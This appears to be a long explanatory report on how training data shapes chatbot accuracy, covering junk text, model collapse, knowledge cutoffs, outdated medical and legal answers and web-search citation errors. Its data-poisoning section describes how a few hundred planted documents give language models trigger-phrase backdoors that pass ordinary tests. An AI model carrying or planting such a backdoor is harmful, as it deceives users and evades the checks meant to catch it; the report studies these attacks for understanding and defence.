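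Repetitive junk did no harm. When the junk seven-eighths consisted of biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times, the models stored as much useful information as before. The damage apparently comes from text that is always new and never worth storing, because it keeps changing the models' weights. The web has plenty of this kind of text, including product serial numbers.

A source label removed most of the damage. The researchers put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, and when each fact appeared 100 times, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 appearances, it disappeared. The model was not told that the token marked useful text, but it could learn this in training because only the text after the token contained repeated facts. In practice, the label could be a web address, such as "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia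 passage.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web text with each page's domain name placed before its text. They left the names out for the last 10 percent of training so that the models would work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests. A model trained normally scored 55.7 percent with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Adding the domain names therefore improved the average about as much as training on 80 billion more tokens. The labels also helped when the team replaced the names with meaningless codes, which suggests that the benefit comes from grouping pages by source rather than from the names themselves.

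The labels also let the researchers steer the finished model. It scored 60.9 percent on a commonsense test when they put the address of a trivia site before each question, and 53.6 percent when they used the address of 4chan, a message board with a reputation for offensive posts. So the model had associated sources with different kinds of answers, some better than others. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to teaching a model which sources to trust, but the model learned only a correlation, and a made-up address that sounded like a quiz site also raised scores.

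Training with labels can also make a model worse at identifying the type of text from a short prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this effect in tests on artificial languages, though it disappeared with longer prompts. Chatbot users often type one-line questions, so labels may help less with those.

The twentyfold loss is probably close to a worst case. The junk biographies looked exactly like the useful ones, whereas a page of serial numbers looks nothing like an encyclopedia article. Developers also filter out much of the web's junk before training, and today's assistants are far larger than the models tested. Junk should still make it harder for a model to learn facts that appear dozens of times rather than millions. Allen-Zhu and Li thought it plausible that a single pass through Common Crawl would show a model the capital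 of the United States a million times. No realistic amount of junk would keep a model from learning that, but junk could keep it from learning the side effects of a rarely prescribed drug.

Junk in the training data may harm a model's reasoning as well as its facts. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the pretraining of four small models on about 1.2 million tokens of posts from X, formerly Twitter. The junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 72.1 percent on grade-school science questions after training on the comparison posts and 57.2 percent after training on the junk. Most of the additional failures occurred because the model answered without working through the problem. Further training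 on 50,000 sample instructions and responses did not repair the damaged model, which remained 17.3 points behind the original.

These numbers are for a model whose extra training consisted entirely of junk. With one-fifth junk, the score was 71.2, less than a point below the comparison. The team also defined junk by content, using another model to flag sensational or superficial posts. Under that definition, a mixture with one-fifth good posts showed no decline on this test. Pretraining mixtures for assistants are much more varied, and X posts would make up a small part of them. Xing and colleagues limit their conclusions to X data and the models they studied. The result is a reason to be careful about updating a finished model on a stream of social media posts, but it is little evidence about a model that saw some in pretraining.

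### Planted falsehoods

Data poisoning means planting false or harmful text where developers are likely to collect it for training. Two teams published major experiments on it in 2025, and their results at first seem to conflict. One team's results imply that attacking a larger model takes proportionally more planted text, while the other's imply that it takes hardly any more.

Daniel Alber and colleagues, writing in *Nature Medicine*, studied how medical misinformation in training data affects a model. According to TechSpot, they replaced some of the text on selected medical topics in the Pile, a public training corpus, with false articles written by GPT-3.5. At the lowest share, 0.001 percent of all training tokens, the model's harmful content rose by 4.8 percent, according to a passage from the paper that Tangermann quotes in *Poison the AI Well*. That share amounted to 2,000 articles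 among 100 billion tokens. They estimated, but did not test, that the same share for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would be 40,000 articles.

Standard tests missed the problem because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. As a partial remedy, the team checked the models' answers against a database of established relations between medical concepts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the medical literature, reports that this check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful answers and that 81.3 percent of the answers it flagged were harmful.

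*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 planted documents created the backdoor and 100 did not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens, about a sixth of the lowest share in the medical study.

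The two kinds of planted text face different competition. Suppose the training text contains $F$ false and $T$ true statements on some question, and the model simply reproduces the mixture. It then gives the false answer with probability

$$\frac{F}{F+T}.$$

Medical misinformation in training data is mixed with a great deal of accurate text. TechSpot reports that the Pile had more than 14 million references to the 60 medical topics in the study. If a developer trains on twenty times as much of the same kind of text, an attacker needs about twenty times as many false statements to keep the same fraction of the text on those topics false. A trigger phrase, by contrast, appears nowhere in the clean text, so every document that contains it is planted, however large the corpus becomes. The attacker only needs to plant enough documents for the model to learn the association.

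The teams also measured different outcomes. Alber's team measured how often a model gave harmful answers to medical questions, while Souly's measured how garbled a model's text became after the trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study general damage, meaning how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text as the share of corrupted tokens grows. They find that the damage follows a power of that share, which fits the idea that the effect of corruption without a trigger depends on its proportion of the data. An attack that needs only 250 documents would barely change their measure.

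The fraction above is a simplification, since a model's answers do not always shift smoothly with the mixture in its training data. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the training of existing models on false statements and found that answers flipped abruptly instead of changing gradually. Answers about concrete, common facts changed more than answers about specialized ones, the reverse of what simple competition would suggest. But these false statements came in a concentrated dose after ordinary pretraining, whereas in a pretraining corpus they would be scattered among trillions of tokens.

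Planted text also has to get through the collection and filtering that come before training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used simulations, to avoid touching live sites, and estimated that about 0.13 percent of crawled pages could carry text added by visitors into a training corpus. Most pages dropped out because they had no place for visitors to write or because the filters rejected them. The filters rejected ordinary comments nearly as often as planted ones, so they were evidently not detecting the slant. Still, 0.13 percent is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Ai2's corpus.

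The same team trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on text containing small amounts of slanted claims, such as reasons to prefer one aircraft maker to another, which shifted the models toward those views. Post-training on clean examples then removed much of the shift, especially in larger models. About 40 percent of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights, and less than 15 percent in one with 709 million.

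Triggered behavior may persist through later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), where planted text made up 0.1 percent of the data, the researchers suspect that larger models retain a backdoor through post-training better than smaller ones. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training, but in a separate experiment they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in their study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviors they triggered as low-stakes.

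GPT-6 Astra's training text is nearly 40 times as large as the largest corpus in the Souly study, and none of these experiments involved a deployed assistant. If the near-constant count holds at that size, a tiny number of documents could still create a backdoor, and passing ordinary tests would be little evidence against one, because those tests do not contain the trigger. Unlike a backdoor, a false maximum dose for Wegovy would have to compete with thousands of pages that give the real one. A rare drug with a dozen pages has a small $T$, so a few false pages, planted or mistaken, could make up much of what the model learned about it. False pages can also affect an answer without being in the training data, if the chatbot finds them in a web search.

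### Text written by models

Chatbots now write some of the web's text, and developers add model-written examples to the training data themselves. Models trained on this text could repeat earlier models' errors and add to them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gave the problem its best-known name, model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the original range of the data, starting with rare cases.

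Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 new texts. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. If that happens and the next model trains only on the new texts, the fact is lost for good. If the fact survives, its share may still have shifted by chance, and the next generation starts from the shifted value. These shifts add up, so after $T$ generations the variance of the share is about $T$ times the variance after one, as long as $T$ is small compared with the number of texts.

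The outcome changes if each new batch of texts joins the old ones instead of replacing them. The original texts that mention the fact are always there, so it can't disappear. Each batch is also a smaller part of the growing pile: it makes up half of the pile in the first generation, a third in the second and a quarter in the third. The variance it adds shrinks with the square of that part, and the total never exceeds

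$$\frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \frac{1}{4^2} + \dots \approx 0.64$$

times the variance from a single generation of replacement, however long the process runs.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replied to Shumailov and colleagues with both theory and experiments, showing that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) later proved that collapse can be avoided even as the real share of the data falls toward zero, provided that the model meets standard statistical conditions and the number of samples grows slightly with each generation. It also constructs cases, which it calls artificial, where those conditions fail and collapse comes arbitrarily fast. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that when synthetic data entirely replaces real data, collapse is unavoidable in a simple statistical model, no matter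 how large each batch is. It argues that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome.

Not everyone accepts that accumulation solves the problem. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that some collapse persists in any mixture unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero, and that larger models degrade more when the synthetic data differs noticeably from the real. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. That paper compares a mixture with the same total amount of purely real data and counts a lasting shortfall as collapse, while the accumulation papers examine whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. Both findings can be true, because a model trained on a growing mixture may never break down and still be worse than one trained on the same amount of human writing. *Position* (2025) objects to treating results based on the stricter definition as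 proof that collapse is coming, and *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview, concludes that careful accumulation avoids the catastrophic outcomes but not all harm.

Developers of current assistants mostly add model-written examples to their training data rather than replace human writing with them. They keep their old web crawls and continue to collect new human writing. The kind of breakdown that Shumailov and colleagues described is therefore unlikely to be why an assistant gets a drug dose wrong. A copied error is the more realistic risk. If an older model gives 2.4 milligrams as Wegovy's current maximum dose in a thousand practice questions, those questions add a thousand incorrect statements to the training data.

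## How training data goes out of date

Laws change, regulators revise drug doses and journals withdraw papers, but a model's weights stay as they were when training ended. Most developers therefore state a knowledge cutoff for each model. These are the cutoffs for some of the main models on sale in December 2026.

| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 |
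| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 for some subjects |

The dates come from Anthropic's current model table, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They are not quite comparable, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives both a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" (June 2026 in each case), while OpenAI gives only one date. Google DeepMind says Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some subjects, but doesn't name them. If medicines are among them, the model's weights probably contain nothing about the 7.2-milligram Wegovy dose, which the FDA approved 14 months after that date. Some developers give no date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a test of how well models report their own knowledge, found no public cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2.

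### The effective cutoff

A model may have learned much less about the last year or two before its stated cutoff than about earlier years. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the source version that a model matches best. The same model can have different effective cutoffs for different sources.

To find it, they took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited pages and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. It should be lowest for the version closest to what the model saw in training. For each month $m$ they dropped the most extreme 2.5 percent of readings at either end, averaged the rest to get $P(m)$, and rescaled the result:

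$$r(m) = \frac{P(m) - \min P}{\max P - \min P}.$$

The effective cutoff is the month in which $r(m)$ is zero.

For models trained on the Pile, the method gave March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. RedPajama's developers had included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted the pages as they stood in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. Most had come in through Common Crawl, whose new releases contain many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. Programs for removing duplicates had missed many of them because even small differences in spacing or citation numbers could keep two copies from matching.

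The method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which companies often don't release. It also compares the wording of whole pages, so a model could predict the 2019 wording of a city's page best and still give the city's 2023 population.

A later paper, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), gave models openings such as "In 2019 there", varying the year, and recorded whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense ("was") or the present or future ("is", "will"). The model's implied present is the first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely. Across 13 models, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method. The two tests measure different things, so the smaller error doesn't clearly make the newer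 one better. Verb tense seems to track when the developer stopped collecting text, while the Wikipedia test tracks which version of the pages dominates the training data. The Wikipedia pages also end in April 2023, so that method could not have given the right date for the five models whose data ran to December 2023.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested models with 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which their scores dropped. Grok 4's score dropped in late 2024, close to the November 2024 cutoff stated by its developer, xAI. The score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, although its stated cutoff was July 2024. It declined to answer only about a third of the questions about later events, so it was often guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from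 then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events, where it declined 95 percent of the questions.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such double drops reflect separate stages of training. That may be right, but at least eleven of the models they tested, from nine companies, have a drop dated February 19 or 26, 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have changed their data collection in the same week. A corpus they all used, or a change in the difficulty of the questions, would explain the matching dates better.

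The models' own answers about their cutoffs were unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was September 2021, and Grok 4's was late 2023, a year too early. Other researchers now estimate a separate cutoff for each task. *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial knowledge, describes one definition of a cutoff as the last month in which a model's tendency to recall facts stays above a set threshold.

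### Why old pages outnumber new ones

Suppose a government raised the income at which people start paying a tax from 12,000 to 15,000, two months before a developer collected its last pages. The developer's crawl contains 900 pages with the old figure and 30 with the new one. If the model reproduces the mixture in its training text, it gives the new figure with probability

$$\frac{30}{30 + 900} \approx 0.032.$$

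The developer can truthfully state a cutoff two months after the change, and the model will still give the old threshold about 97 times in 100. If new pages kept appearing at 15 a month and nobody published the old figure again, the new figure would take five years from the change to appear on as many pages as the old one. For the model to give the new figure half the time now, the developer would have to count each of the 30 pages containing it thirty times in training. For the model to be right nine times in ten, the developer would have to count each one 270 times. Either way, it would first have to identify those pages.

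Real models do somewhat better than this, because many of the 900 pages name the tax year and remain correct for that year. The model can use these dates to tell the two threshold figures apart, but only if the question names the year.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes answers that became outdated after a model's cutoff from answers that were already outdated by then. Suppose a football club's coach was A, then B when the model's training data ended, and is now C. A model that answers B is outdated only because its data ended, but one that answers A has missed a change that happened before its cutoff, so a later cutoff might not help.

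Medical research provides direct evidence of the imbalance. The Cochrane Collaboration publishes reviews that combine the evidence on a medical question. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) counted how often the title of each review appeared in the public corpus behind Ai2's OLMo 2 model. The average count fell almost steadily from the earliest reviews to the latest, probably because the older ones had had more time to spread across the web.

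### Where old data does harm

Retracted papers are a clear case, since a journal has formally withdrawn them. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three downloadable models on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention before or after retraction. All had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. GPT-OSS-120B described 82 percent of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84 percent and DeepSeek R1 88 percent. All three models missed the retractions of 125 papers. When a model did report a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason.

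The models rarely made the opposite error of calling a sound article retracted. When they had the full texts, they did so 55 times on a comparison set of 34,070 sound articles. Thelwall notes that many of the answers that missed a retraction mentioned the absence of a notice in the supplied abstract, as if the model had only scanned that text. The form of the question may therefore explain some of the failures.

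Vladika and colleagues tested eight models on 512 medical questions for which a later Cochrane review had reached a different verdict. There were three possible verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The models gave the superseded verdict 32 to 41 percent of the time, while random guessing would give it about a third of the time. The researchers' larger set of 16,501 questions gives better evidence of outdated knowledge. The models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it, although their training data ran to 2023.

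*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 721 multiple-choice questions built from successive versions of clinical guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7 percent of the time, the superseded one 15.1 percent, and either of the other wrong answers only 2.9 percent. The superseded share ranged from 7.6 percent for GPT-4o, which answered "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions, to 27.1 percent for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy declined gradually as the newer guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. A gradual decline would be expected if recent guidance simply appears on fewer pages.

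An outdated answer can be hard to spot. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan. The European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the drug in 2025, after the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. A model trained on the earlier guideline can still recommend the drug and support the advice with trial results that doctors once accepted, which could delay a better treatment.

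Legal rules can change from one day to the next. For *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), Prior, Schultz and Grabmair wrote 115 questions whose answers depend on changes to German statutes after November 1, 2024. In one, a tenant objects by email to the end of a lease. The objection needed a handwritten signature before January 1, 2025, but an email has been enough since then. Relying only on what they learned in training, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 40 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached it 24 percent of the time.

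Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing would have done better than either model. None of GPT-5.1's answers had fully correct legal reasoning. Both models were instructed in the prompt to decline if they lacked the information, but only Claude did so, 22 times. When given only the versions of the statutes in force on the relevant date, both models reached the right conclusion 83 to 87 percent of the time.

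Programmers run into this problem when a software library drops a function and an assistant keeps using it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which 25 to 38 percent of models' calls to functions in eight Python libraries were to deprecated ones, which the maintainers advise against using or plan to remove. Old code is also slow to disappear from the training data. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22 percent of uses of deprecated functions.

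Ashik and colleagues tested 11 models on 270 library changes and described each change in the prompt. About three-quarters of the resulting programs at least partly adopted the change, and 42.6 percent of those ran. With full documentation, 66.4 percent ran. Outdated knowledge explains only some of the failures. Of the programs that failed to adopt a change, 16.4 percent used the old function and 42.1 percent left out the required one. The models were older and mostly smaller than the ones people now pay for.

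### Remedies within the model

Developers train newer models on more recent text. Anthropic's stated cutoff moved from January 2026 for Fable 5 to June 2026 for Fable 5.1, which it released on September 1. This helps with events that many pages cover, but less with a little-noticed change to a tax threshold, because the new crawl also collects the old pages. Giving a recent source extra weight can help. The Pile included its Wikipedia copy three times, and when others removed the duplicates, the model's effective cutoff moved earlier. Updating an existing model risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model had already learned.

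Another approach, which Dhingra and colleagues proposed in 2022, is to attach a date to each document, so that a model can learn that 12,000 belongs to one year and 15,000 to the next. The right date can be hard to find. Text extraction can strip it from a page, and the crawl date is a poor substitute, because Cheng and colleagues found 2016 versions of Wikipedia pages in crawls from 2023. Today's models also don't sort facts by year very well. When Guan and colleagues asked about an older guideline and named its year, models were only 25 to 54 percent as accurate as they were on the current one.

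Companies can also put today's date in the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small model to use such a date, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. Its answers gave the right year 94.6 percent of the time, but its verb tenses shifted to match in only 1.7 percent of cases. The best of the newer models they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, always gave the right year and shifted its tenses in 53.3 percent of cases. The test is harsher than ordinary use, in which an assistant usually has to adjust by only a year or so. The larger problem is that the date provides no information about events after a model's cutoff. GPT-6 Astra can use the date to work out that seven months have passed since its cutoff, which is a good reason to search the web, but it can't work out the new tax threshold.

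Even a model that has the new guidance in its prompt may use only part of it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by giving them revised recommendations. The small model Qwen3-4B recognized the revision in 90.8 percent of its responses but fully applied it in only 58.5 percent. The strongest model still had a gap of 20.1 percentage points between the two rates.

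The last remedy is to edit individual facts in the model's weights. Editing methods find a small set of weights that strongly affect an answer and adjust them until the model gives the new one. Van Adrichem and colleagues used one method to change the year a model stated. The model then stated all eight target years exactly, but the year implied by its verb tenses stayed between 2020 and 2023. A second method moved the implied year to within six years of each target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. A developer who edited Wegovy's maximum dose might still find the old figure in answers to differently worded questions.

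Unlearning methods train a model to stop giving an old answer, but they do not by themselves teach it the new one. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) compares several of these methods on deprecated functions. It scores them on whether the model stops using the old function, uses the new one and keeps its other programming skills, because improving one of these can worsen another.

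Someone also has to notice each change before anyone can make the edit. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 medical questions more than once, and its verdict had changed on 512 of them.

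## What changes when a chatbot searches the web

A chatbot that searches the web can rely on other people to notice when a fact changes, because a regulator or a newspaper has usually published the new one already. To get from the question to the answer, though, the system must decide whether to search, write a query, rank the results, select passages, write the answer and attach citations. If each of these six steps worked 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would work in

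$$0.97^6 \approx 0.83$$

of cases, and about one answer in six would have a fault somewhere. The 97 percent is only an illustration, because the companies do not publish success rates for each step.

### From the question to the citation

In many assistants, the model starts a search by producing a search request instead of an answer. Its weights affect how likely it is to search, so a model with outdated knowledge may fail to search when it needs to. In January 2026, Wired asked several assistants about the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Some gave wildly inaccurate answers, including a denial that it had happened, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). If a model's training ended before that month, Maduro is still in office in its training data, so the question appears to contain a mistake.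 A question about a drug's maximum dose doesn't even seem to concern recent events, so the model has less reason to search.

The model's search query can carry over the user's assumptions. If someone asks whether 2.4 milligrams is the most Wegovy they can take, the model may search for "Wegovy 2.4 mg maximum", which matches old pages better than new ones. The language of the query also matters. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told the US public radio network NPR about false stories that had been debunked only in Turkish (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). A chatbot found the Turkish pages and summarized them for him, but an English search might have missed them.

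A search engine then ranks the pages, and the system keeps the top few. Ranking can put an old or deceptive page first. The Decoder, a news site, reports that chatbots confused long-established newspapers with Russian propaganda sites that had similar names. A list of banned sites solves only part of this problem. *SWARM* (2026) examines 2,183 documents in nine languages, collected from four search engines, in which annotators marked those that supported pro-Kremlin narratives. A filter based on known propaganda outlets missed most of the marked documents, because such support also appeared on mainstream sites.

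Some systems cut long pages into passages and give the model only the closest matches. A common method turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, $q$ and $p$, that represent their meaning, and ranks the passages by

$$\frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}.$$

The score approaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Choosing passages by this score can separate a statement from its conditions. A question about the maximum dose would closely match the sentence in the British regulator's notice that gives the 7.2-milligram dose, but if the notice's limit on body mass index fell in another passage, that limit might not reach the model. Fetching the pages in full, as Claude does, avoids this problem but gives the model more text to sort through.

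The model writes its answer from the question, the fetched text and its weights, and the fetched text may contradict the weights. A figure in the context window strongly influences the answer, but the model sometimes answers from its weights instead, as the tests with revised medical guidance and current German statutes showed.

A model can also replace a correct answer from its training with a wrong one from a web page. NPR found more state-aligned news sites in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a false story than in those where it succeeded, although better sources may have been missing for those stories. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions found, however, that curated evidence improved models' performance. They tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots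 Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

Finally, the system attaches citations, which either the model writes along with the text or another program adds afterwards by matching sentences to pages. A citation can name a real source that does not support the sentence. Meta AI, for example, said the French magazine Le Point had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. NPR found that the magazine had published no such report. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine.

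NPR also describes a study of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims. Only a small fraction of these claims were fabricated; the rest lacked citations. So most of these failures left readers unable to check a claim, which is less serious than a false claim. Google replied that an overview sometimes combines several pages. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so many readers would not notice either problem.

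### Tests of citations and news answers

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested AI search tools on citation alone. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave excerpts to eight tools, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Search Engine Land lists the tools as ChatGPT search, Perplexity and its paid Pro version, DeepSeek search, Microsoft Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini.

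Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight AI search tools by asking them to identify news articles from excerpts. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and the report concluded that all eight were bad at citing news. Perplexity did best, with 37 percent wrong, and Grok-3 did worst, with 94 percent wrong, according to Futurism. Ordinary users seldom make this kind of request, so the error rates do not apply to everyday questions, but they do show how often a tool can name the right source when it already has the article's words.

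The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) adds that ChatGPT was the only tool to answer all 200 of its queries, getting 28 percent completely right and 57 percent completely wrong. The Next Web argues that such results had not improved a year later, citing a May 2026 Bloomberg study that found ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok still unreliable on news, with ChatGPT the worst of the four at crediting outlets. The Bloomberg study is evidence that the problem continues, but it does not measure change on the same questions.

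The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much broader test of news answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, evaluated ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion toolkit from the BBC/EBU team. The EBU (2025) reported in its press release that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

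Gemini raised these averages. It had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers. The full BBC/EBU report found significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of Gemini's answers, compared with less than 25 percent for every other assistant. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three together had significant issues in about 35 percent of theirs. Sourcing errors trouble publishers regardless of any copyright claim over the fetched articles, because readers may blame a newspaper for a mistake that a chatbot attributed to it.

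In an earlier BBC test, 51 percent of answers to questions about the broadcaster's own coverage had significant issues. Within a year, the figure had fallen to 37 percent in the later study, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The EBU has said it wants to continue the research, but no 2026 repeat appears to have come out, so the effect of newer models on these figures is unknown. The raters worked for news organizations, which compete with chatbots for readers, and the headline figures include no comparison with ordinary web searches.

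Newer chatbots do not do better on every test, partly because they answer more questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks chatbots about false stories in the news. The share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). Over the same year, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero as they gained access to the live web.

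The share of responses that neither declined nor repeated the claim therefore also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the false share rose from $18/69 \approx 26$ percent to 35 percent. Searching gave users more correct answers, but the number of false answers grew faster.

### Tests of health answers

In June 2026, a fifth of the health answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in one test were "highly problematic", according to the doctor and columnist Houston (2026) in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*. In October, the physician Yesil (2026) reported in *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* that consumer chatbots failed nearly 24 percent of basic health questions.

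Researchers at Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco led the NOHARM study, which compared models' advice on 100 clinical cases with a standard developed by 29 board-certified physicians. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the advice could have caused severe harm in 8.9 percent of cases for GPT-5.5, the best model, and 24.5 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, the worst.

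GPT-5.5 is the newer of the two models, but they come from different companies, so its age may not explain the gap. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. The headline percentages count advice that doctors judged dangerous, not patients who were harmed. They also don't separate mistakes that came from a model's weights from those that came from pages it fetched, so they don't show whether searching makes health answers safer.

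### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of Kremlin-linked websites that translate and republish large amounts of pro-Kremlin material. According to The Decoder, one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Some researchers suspect that the network is really aimed at AI systems, a tactic they call LLM grooming. The material could reach a chatbot through its training data, as in data poisoning, or through a web search.

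In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5 percent of their answers, debunked it in 48.2 percent and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 percent. A month later, researchers in Manchester and Bern got a far lower rate. Their study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found that 21 of 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim, and 34, or 8 percent, linked to a Pravda site.

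The team asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, four times in each city, so each question produced 32 answers. How often a Pravda link appeared depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major news outlets had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Questions adapted from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
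| Narrow claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced no links to the Pravda network. All the links came in answers to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia. The choice of chatbot mattered as much. ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to the network, Grok did so six times, and Copilot did so 28 times in its 80 answers to the narrower questions, a rate of 35 percent.

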